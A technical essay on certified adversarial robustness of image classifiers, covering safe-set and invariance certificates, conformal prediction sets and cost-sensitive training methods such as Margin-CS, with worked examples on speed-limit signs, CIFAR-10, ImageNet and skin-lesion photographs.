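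*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) turns this into a general rule of choosing the action with the best worst case over the labels in the set. For {50, 80}, the car drives at 50. The paper proves that this rule is optimal for a cautious decision maker who knows only the set and its guarantee. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the set doesn't include a numerical estimate of risk, so it doesn't show whether 80 is nearly as likely as 50 or barely plausible.

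The rule also does not account for the possibility that the true label is outside the set. With a 90 per cent guarantee, this can happen for up to one sign in ten, which is a lot if a mistake could kill somebody. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) therefore proposes a rule that also weighs labels outside the set when an error there would be catastrophic. It reports fewer critical mistakes than the simpler rule.

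A guarantee averaged over all actions can also allow frequent errors after one of them. If the car reads 1,000 signs and decides to drive at 100 after 120 of them, a 90 per cent guarantee allows 100 misses, all of which could fall among those 120. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) instead requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action the system chooses. This can produce larger sets or make the system choose a safe default action more often, which seems a reasonable trade-off for a car.

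### What each method guarantees

| Method | Guarantee against attacks up to size r | Applies to | Source of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-set certificate in a test | The output stays safe | this test picture | cost matrix and true label |
| Column certificate in use | The answer is safe, if the classifier reads the original correctly | this picture | cost matrix and predicted label |
| Affinity sets | The labels of the received picture and the original share a group | this picture | developer's groups and network's ranking |
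| Robust conformal prediction | The set contains the true label with a chosen probability | the average picture | labelled data |

The third column matters most when errors cluster. A method can average 90 per cent and still fail on every sign photographed at night, if such pictures are rare enough. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the 2026 paper by Zargarbashi and colleagues, shows why developers may accept an average anyway. It relaxes the invariance certificate so that, on average, the system wrongly approves at most 5 per cent of inputs after an attack has changed their label. The certificate then needs one run of the network instead of the 1,950 that smoothing needed, but the share of ImageNet pictures certified falls from 70 to 56 per cent.

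For the car, a column certificate with a cautious fallback seems the best choice when the classifier rarely misreads clean signs. Conformal sets are more useful when the classifier often misreads them, if the developer has labelled pictures from the conditions in which the car will drive.

### Attacked inputs can have certificates too

*Position*, the 2025 paper by Cullen, Montague, Erfani and Rubinstein, argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure. Its first theorem states that both correct and incorrect labels can have certificates, so a certificate doesn't show whether somebody has attacked the input. In their extreme example, a classifier assigns the same label to every input with probability 0.75, so every input gets a certificate even though most of the labels are wrong. They add that many academic papers call the radius the distance to the nearest adversarial example,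 which is correct only if the true class is known.

Mangal and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this one, that an input with a certificate is not an adversarial example. The two results are compatible because Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker stays within the certified radius, and they count an attack as successful only if it changes the label that the clean input would have received. Suppose an attacker moves an image of a 50 sign by 0.6, to a point where the classifier outputs 80 and outputs nothing lower within 0.3. The column certificate at radius 0.3 is valid, but the original image lies outside that radius. The disagreement is therefore about whether attackers can be relied on to stay within the certified radius, which nobody can check from the received image.

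This criticism applies just as much to safe sets. An attacked picture can have either an invariance certificate or a safe-set certificate, and the safe-set certificate is often easier to obtain because its condition is looser.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and they recommend giving access only to trusted users. A safe set may make this problem slightly worse, because a serious attacker wants to know the distance to a harmful change of label. A safe-set radius gives a minimum for that distance, whereas an invariance radius gives only a minimum distance to any change.

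Their second theorem concerns the choice of norm. For an input with d numbers, a certificate with radius r_p in the ℓp norm guarantees nothing against ℓq attacks larger than

min( d^(1/q − 1/p), 1 ) × r_p.

For an ImageNet picture, this conversion turns an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 into an ℓ∞ limit of about a third of one brightness level. Rotating or shifting the picture slightly can exceed any of these limits while leaving the sign readable. A safe set doesn't help here either, because it changes which labels are acceptable, not the kinds of perturbation the proof covers. Even if it makes the ℓ2 radius nine times as large, the converted limit is still only three brightness levels.

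Mangal and colleagues defend ℓp certificates as a minimum requirement. They argue that nobody can formally define in general when two pictures look alike, and that methods for ℓp distances extend to some other changes, such as rotations up to a fixed angle. This is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't protect a car whose certificate covers only ℓ2 changes from other kinds of change.

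Cullen and colleagues answer two objections to their position. The first is that any improvement in robustness makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete. They agree, but think the word "guarantee" will probably lead users to neglect other defences, producing what they call "security theatre". The second is that certificates are still tools for specialists, so researchers aren't responsible for public misunderstanding. They reply that specialists also need to know the limits, and that people without technical training may overestimate what a certificate proves. This risk is greater for safe sets, because "the car cannot misread this sign dangerously" sounds more reassuring than "the label will not change".

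## Training for safe-set certificates and what the experiments show

Ordinary training rarely produces a useful certified radius, whichever labels the developer accepts. The developer has to train specifically for one, and can focus that training on the errors marked unsafe in the cost matrix. Zhang and Evans first did this for deterministic certificates on small networks, and later work extended the idea to smoothed classifiers.

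### Putting costs into the training objective

For an image of true class j and an unsafe label k, Zhang and Evans compute J_jk, a proven lower bound on the lead f_j − f_k over all perturbations within an ℓ∞ limit. The image gets a certificate if J_jk is at least zero for every unsafe k. This is the fixed-class condition with the true label as the fixed class. A 50 sign therefore gets a certificate if 50 provably outscores 80 and 100, even if 30 outscores 50.

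The method computes the bound by replacing the bent graph of each ReLU unit with a triangle. If a unit's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the triangle has corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At an input of 0, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.5, although the real unit outputs 0. With this replacement, finding the smallest possible lead becomes a linear program. Every linear program has a dual problem, and any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the lead, even if it isn't the best one. One pass through a second network, built from the same weights, produces such a solution. Ordinary training methods can then adjust the weights to raise the bound.

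The training objective, which the network should make as small as possible, is

(1/N) Σ_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + α Σ_j (1/N_j) Σ_{i in class j} log( 1 + Σ_{k in Ω_j} C_jk exp(−J_jk(x_i)) ).

The first part is the usual classification loss L, averaged over all N unaltered training images. The second part covers only classes with at least one unsafe label. Dividing by N_j, the number of images in class j, gives a rare class as much weight as a common one, which matters when the rare class is, for example, cancerous lesions. The number α sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness.

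Suppose that misreading a 50 sign as 80 has a cost of 1 and misreading it as 100 has a cost of 5, and that the guaranteed leads over these labels are 1.0 and 2.0. The terms in the sum inside the logarithm are then 0.37 for 80 and 0.68 for 100, so training puts more weight on 100 even though its guaranteed lead is larger. The label 30 has zero cost and drops out of the sum. Since 5 × exp(−J) is about exp(−(J − 1.6)), a cost of 5 acts as a safety margin that requires an extra lead of 1.6, rather than as a fivefold increase in training effort.

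Zhang and Evans tested many cost matrices on handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel value by 51 of the 255 brightness levels on the digits, but by only 2 levels on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of relevant test images without a guarantee against the errors that count:

| Errors that count | Trained for overall robustness | Trained with costs |
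|---|---|---|
| Digits: 4 read as 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Digits: any other digit read as 1 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Digits: 8 read as anything else | 22.3% | 5.8% |
| Digits: even digit read as anything else | 13.1% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10: frog read as bird | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10: anything else read as deer | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10: dog read as anything else | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10: animal read as vehicle | 16.7% | 7.4% |

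Both columns use the same criterion, so the whole difference comes from training. The difference is largest when few errors count, as one would expect if the network has limited capacity. The second row and the deer row protect a column of the cost matrix instead of a row. A system needs this kind of protection before it can rely on a particular answer.

Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall much on the digits, and it improved on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 error rate on these images was 31.8 per cent for the network trained for overall robustness and between 24.8 and 31.6 per cent for those trained with costs. Some of this improvement may not be due to the costs, because the baseline's objective has no separate term for unaltered images and no α to tune. A network trained on the new objective with a cost of 1 for every error would have been a fairer comparison. A few of the results also rest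 on very few images. For 0 read as 2, the share of images without a guarantee fell from 0.92 to 0.31 per cent, or from nine images to three.

Zhang and Evans tested graded costs by imagining a forger who alters the digits on a cheque and gains the square of the difference. They measured robust cost, which is the summed cost of all errors that the certificate fails to exclude, averaged over images. Training with costs lowered it from 2.25 to 0.95 when the forger profited only from increases, and from 3.34 to 1.55 when the forger profited only from decreases. On CIFAR-10, they made misclassifying a vehicle as an animal ten times as costly as confusing two vehicles, and robust cost fell by less, from 4.18 to 3.10.

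They also tried ordinary cost-sensitive training, which weighs errors on unaltered images only. In this test, reading a digit too low had a cost of 0.1, and reading it too high had a cost equal to the squared difference. Cost-sensitive training reduced the average cost without an attack from 0.054 to 0.016, but the robust cost stayed at 85.197, the same as for a network with no special training. The robust cost is exactly 85.197 when the certificate rules out no costly error for any of the 10,000 test digits, so the method could prove nothing about either network. This does not show that every attack would succeed.

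Network size is the main limitation. The digit network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and the CIFAR-10 network had four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The computation can grow with the square of the network's size, so the larger network needed an approximation that makes the results slightly worse. Xin, Backes and Zhang (2023) adapted the method to ℓ2 perturbations in *Provably Robust Cost-Sensitive Learning via Randomized Smoothing*, an early version of the 2025 paper on safe-set radii. They ran out of memory at a radius of 0.5. At 0.25, the method certified 94.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 cats against being labelled as dogs, but the network labelled only 48.0 per cent of all pictures correctly. Their own smoothed classifier certified 92.4 per cent of cats at a radius of 0.5 and labelled 67.3 per cent of all pictures correctly.

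### Training for a smoothed classifier's radius

A smoothed classifier's radius is hard to train for because it depends on votes. Suppose the base classifier scores the label "50" at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on three noisy copies of a sign, and the label "80" at 0.05, 0.3 and 0.5. The vote is two to one for "50". If a slight change to the weights raises the 0.6 to 0.61, the vote is still two to one, so the counts give training no signal that the change helped.

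The usual remedy is to average the scores themselves, which add up to 1 over all labels, and use the averages in the radius formula in place of the class probabilities. The resulting soft radius changes with every small change in the weights, but it is not a guarantee, so the developer still has to certify the finished network with real votes.

Xin and colleagues build on MACER, a 2020 method that trains for the invariance radius in this way. MACER adds a penalty for each correctly classified image whose soft radius is below a threshold γ, and the penalty shrinks to zero as the radius approaches γ. It adds no penalty for misclassified images, whose radius would be negative, and relies on the ordinary classification loss to correct them.

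Their method, Margin-CS, treats sensitive classes, meaning those with at least one unsafe label, differently from the rest. Its objective has three parts:

- the ordinary classification loss, for all images;
- a margin penalty on the invariance radius, for images of the other classes whose radius lies between 0 and γ₁;
- a margin penalty on the safe-set radius, for images of sensitive classes whose radius lies between −γ₂ and γ₂.

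They set γ₁ to 4 and γ₂ to 16. The second threshold is far larger than any radius sampling could certify at the noise levels they used, so in practice no sensitive image ever counts as finished during training. The negative lower limit includes sensitive images that the network currently misclassifies. This works only if the radius can be negative, so its first term would have to use the true label or the most likely safe label. Their written definition instead uses the most likely label overall.

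When the safe set contains several labels, the third part can reward the network for reading a 50 sign as 30, since that also avoids 80 and 100. To protect ordinary accuracy in this case, Xin and colleagues apply the second part to all images, including those of the sensitive classes.

A simpler alternative is to multiply the classification loss for sensitive images by a constant. Xin and colleagues adapted three standard methods this way: plain training on noisy images, which they call Gaussian; SmoothAdv, which trains on attacked images; and SmoothMix, which discourages confident predictions on images pushed far from their class. They tried constants from 1.0 to 2.0 and found 1.1 best in nearly every case. Reweighting can make errors on cat images count more, but it can't penalize mistaking a cat for a dog more than mistaking it for a frog.

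The tuning results show which part of Margin-CS does the work. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 cats with a certificate at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.5 and every wrong label unsafe. Overall accuracy on unaltered pictures is in brackets:

| | γ₂ = 8 | γ₂ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| γ₁ = 8 | 33.8% (66.0%) | 46.3% (64.5%) |
| γ₁ = 4 | 50.7% (67.0%) | 58.3% (66.1%) |
| γ₁ = 2 | 63.3% (65.4%) | 70.5% (63.0%) |

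MACER, with a threshold of 8 for every class, certified 18.9 per cent in the same comparison. The increase from there to 33.8 per cent probably comes from including misread cats. Halving the threshold for the other nine classes adds another 17 points without reducing overall accuracy, while doubling the threshold for cats instead adds 12 or 13. (The 2023 text states that raising γ₁ helps, but its own figures show the opposite.) Lowering the threshold for the other classes is thus at least as effective as raising it for the sensitive one. This is the most direct support in these experiments for the argument that invariance training wastes effort on distinctions that don't matter.

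### Gains from the certificate and gains from training

A safe-set certificate can cover more images than an invariance certificate for two reasons. It asks for less, and training can concentrate on what it asks for. Published comparisons often change both at once, but the CIFAR-10 experiments allow a separation because the sensitive class is "cat" in three of the tests and only the unsafe labels differ. The radius equals σ in every column:

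| Unsafe labels for a cat | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | Best reweighted method, σ = 0.25 | Margin-CS, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine others | 22.3% | 40.7% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Bird, deer and dog | 33.6% | 51.5% | 73.8% | 91.4% |
| Dog only | 50.4% | 67.4% | 81.1% | 93.5% |

Each Gaussian column describes a single network trained without using the costs. Its certified share rises down the column only because fewer labels count as unsafe. At σ = 0.5 the share more than doubles, even though dog is the label most easily confused with cat and so is probably the hardest single label to rule out.

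In the top row, every error counts, so the safe-set radius and the invariance radius are the same and any improvement comes from training. At σ = 0.25, training adds 28 points for Margin-CS, and accepting every label except dog adds 27 points without retraining. Together they add 53, so the two gains hardly overlap. At σ = 0.5, the best standard method certifies 27.3 per cent of cats and Margin-CS certifies 54.8 per cent in the 2025 paper. This doubling is a real improvement in invariance for one class, and none of it comes from the weaker guarantee.

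Xin and colleagues also compared the two radii directly by certifying the same pictures with both formulas. They kept the network fixed and varied the number of unsafe labels for cats. The safe-set formula certified more cats in every case, and the gap widened as the number of unsafe labels fell.

The lower rows are ambiguous because the two versions treat misclassified pictures differently. If only dog is unsafe, a cat classified as a frog has a safe label. The 2023 version counts that picture as certified if dog stays far enough behind, while the 2025 version gives every misclassified picture a radius of zero. Both report 50.4 per cent for the Gaussian network, so at least one version doesn't follow its stated rule. Under the stricter rule, an invariance certificate could never cover more than 22.3 per cent of cats, and the rise to 50.4 per cent would come entirely from correctly labelled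 pictures.

Margin-CS's lead over reweighting is less certain than its lead over standard training. With apparently the same settings, its certified share for cats at σ = 0.5 is 51 per cent in one table, 54.8 in the main results, 58.3 in the tuning results and 62.8 in the 2023 version. MACER's figure varies between 18.9 and 27.3. The best reweighted method reached 53.5 per cent in the 2023 version, which is within Margin-CS's range. The lead looks more solid when only some labels are unsafe, a case where reweighting cannot represent the developer's requirements. With bird, deer and dog unsafe, Margin-CS leads by nearly 18 points at σ = 0.25.

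Developers can also choose how much accuracy to give up. Raising the weight on both margin penalties from 1 to 6 increased the certified share of cats from 22 to 81 per cent and lowered overall accuracy from 69 to 58 per cent. Both groups of researchers tuned their methods to stay close to the baselines' accuracy, so "no loss of accuracy" is partly a result of that choice.

### Larger pictures

Gains were smaller on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. When classes are rarely confused, both the certificate and the training have less room to improve results. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, Margin-CS certified 75.6 per cent of petrol pump images against any error, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best standard method. The figures were 94.2 and 90.9 per cent against the single error of misclassifying a pump as a church.

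On the full ImageNet collection, Xin and colleagues protected street signs, traffic lights, and two classes of lizard, with σ and the radius both at 0.5:

| | Best standard method | Best reweighted method | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street signs certified | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| Traffic lights certified | 67% | 78% | 76% |
| Lizards certified | 45% | 53% | 61% |
| Overall accuracy | 57–58% | 49–52% | 53–54% |

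They write that Margin-CS is consistently best, although a reweighted method beats it on traffic lights. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference between 78 and 76 per cent would be one picture. The reported 67 per cent is impossible with 50 pictures, so they may have used a different sample. Overall accuracy is about three to five points lower than with the standard methods. That is a large loss for protecting one or two classes out of 1,000, and most of it must come from classes that nobody chose to weaken.

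The ImageNet tests show that the method runs on large networks, unlike Zhang and Evans's method. They don't test a safe set, because every wrong label counts as unsafe, so mistaking a traffic light for a street sign counts the same as mistaking it for a lizard.

### Skin lesions

The medical test uses HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. Xin and colleagues merged its seven classes into benign and malignant, and counted a prediction as unsafe only if it labelled a malignant lesion benign. In the 2025 paper, with σ and the radius both at 0.5, Margin-CS certifies 34.4 per cent of malignant lesions. When nobody attacks, it correctly labels 41.3 per cent of malignant lesions (its recall) and misses the other 58.7 per cent.

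Overall accuracy does not reveal the poor recall. The 2023 version reports 83.1 per cent accuracy for its method, but by the published counts 83.8 per cent of the photographs are benign, so a program that always answered "benign" would score about the same. (The paper lists the larger malignant group as dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, but the group's count of 1,113 photographs matches the number of melanomas in the collection.) The heavy noise probably causes much of the poor recall, since a mole and a melanoma can look only slightly different.

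The developer could improve both figures without retraining by lowering the voting threshold, as Delattre and colleagues do for their content filter. The smoothed classifier now answers "malignant" when more than half of the noisy copies get that label. If the threshold were 16 per cent instead, every lesion flagged today would stay flagged under any attack of size 0.5, because with σ = 0.5 such an attack moves Φ⁻¹(p) by at most 1, and Φ(−1) is 0.16. Ignoring sampling error, the certified share would rise from 34.4 to at least 41.3 per cent, and recall would rise too. There would be more false alarms, but the experiment's cost matrix gives them a cost of zero.

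The underlying problem is that the matrix assigns zero penalty to false alarms. Taken literally, this makes calling every lesion malignant the best policy, which no clinic would accept. The researchers prevent this by also watching overall accuracy during tuning, which adds an unstated penalty for false alarms. Writing that penalty into the matrix would let others see the judgement and correct it.

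### Where the costs came from

None of these experiments used costs measured in a real application. Zhang and Evans call their collections "toy datasets" with no obvious cost matrix for a meaningful security task, and they designed matrices to represent various kinds of task. Xin and colleagues chose "cat" and "gas pump" at random. Their lesion matrix has a practical basis, but with only two labels, a safe set must contain either the correct label alone or both labels. The results show that training can follow many different matrices, but not how much a safe set would help in a particular application. That depends on whether the application can tolerate the confusions its classifier makes. Gao and colleagues' severity tables for traffic signs would allow such a test, but neither group had them.

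*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) uses conformal prediction to choose clinical actions under a limit on harm. It includes a check that the certificate papers would benefit from. It repeats its comparison of methods with the penalties for the most serious errors halved and doubled, to see whether the ranking depends on their exact values. Its proposed method matched or beat the main alternative on severe errors with the original penalties and with both changes. Proving a limit on harm can be difficult, however. When the paper required proof that harm stayed within 1 per cent, no decision threshold passed on its skin-lesion images.

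### Classes without protection

Training that protects one class takes something from its neighbours. Xin and colleagues compared MACER with a Margin-CS network that protected cats against every error, and counted mistakes on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures:

| | MACER | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|
| Cats misread | 40.1% | 11.1% |
| Dogs read as cats | 13.6% | 44.3% |
| Dogs read as something else | 17.4% | 9.2% |

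The share of dogs labelled correctly falls from 69.0 to 46.5 per cent, but overall accuracy barely changes because a gain on cats nearly offsets the loss. Errors on dogs under attack also rise. Xin and colleagues consider the change acceptable under a cost matrix that gives no weight to misclassifying dogs, and suggest more balanced training as future work.

The answer "cat" also becomes less reliable. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so at most 67 per cent of the pictures that the new network calls cats are cats, compared with at most 82 per cent for MACER. With speed limits, a developer who protects 100 signs against every misreading may get a network that reads more 80 signs as 100. Cars would then speed past 80 signs without any attack, even though all the certificates for the 100 signs were valid. The cost matrix has to include the errors that training is likely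 to cause, but the developer may discover those errors only by looking at the full table of mistakes after training.

*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, a 2025 paper, proves an upper limit on the error of a smoothed classifier's worst class and trains the network to lower that limit. The training penalises the largest eigenvalue of the smoothed confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier gives each class each wrong label. This eigenvalue summarises how large and concentrated the errors are. The method does not weight errors by harm, so it might mainly reduce errors that matter little. Combined with a cost matrix, though, a penalty of this kind could keep the accuracy lost in protecting "cat" from falling entirely on a neighbouring class such as "dog".
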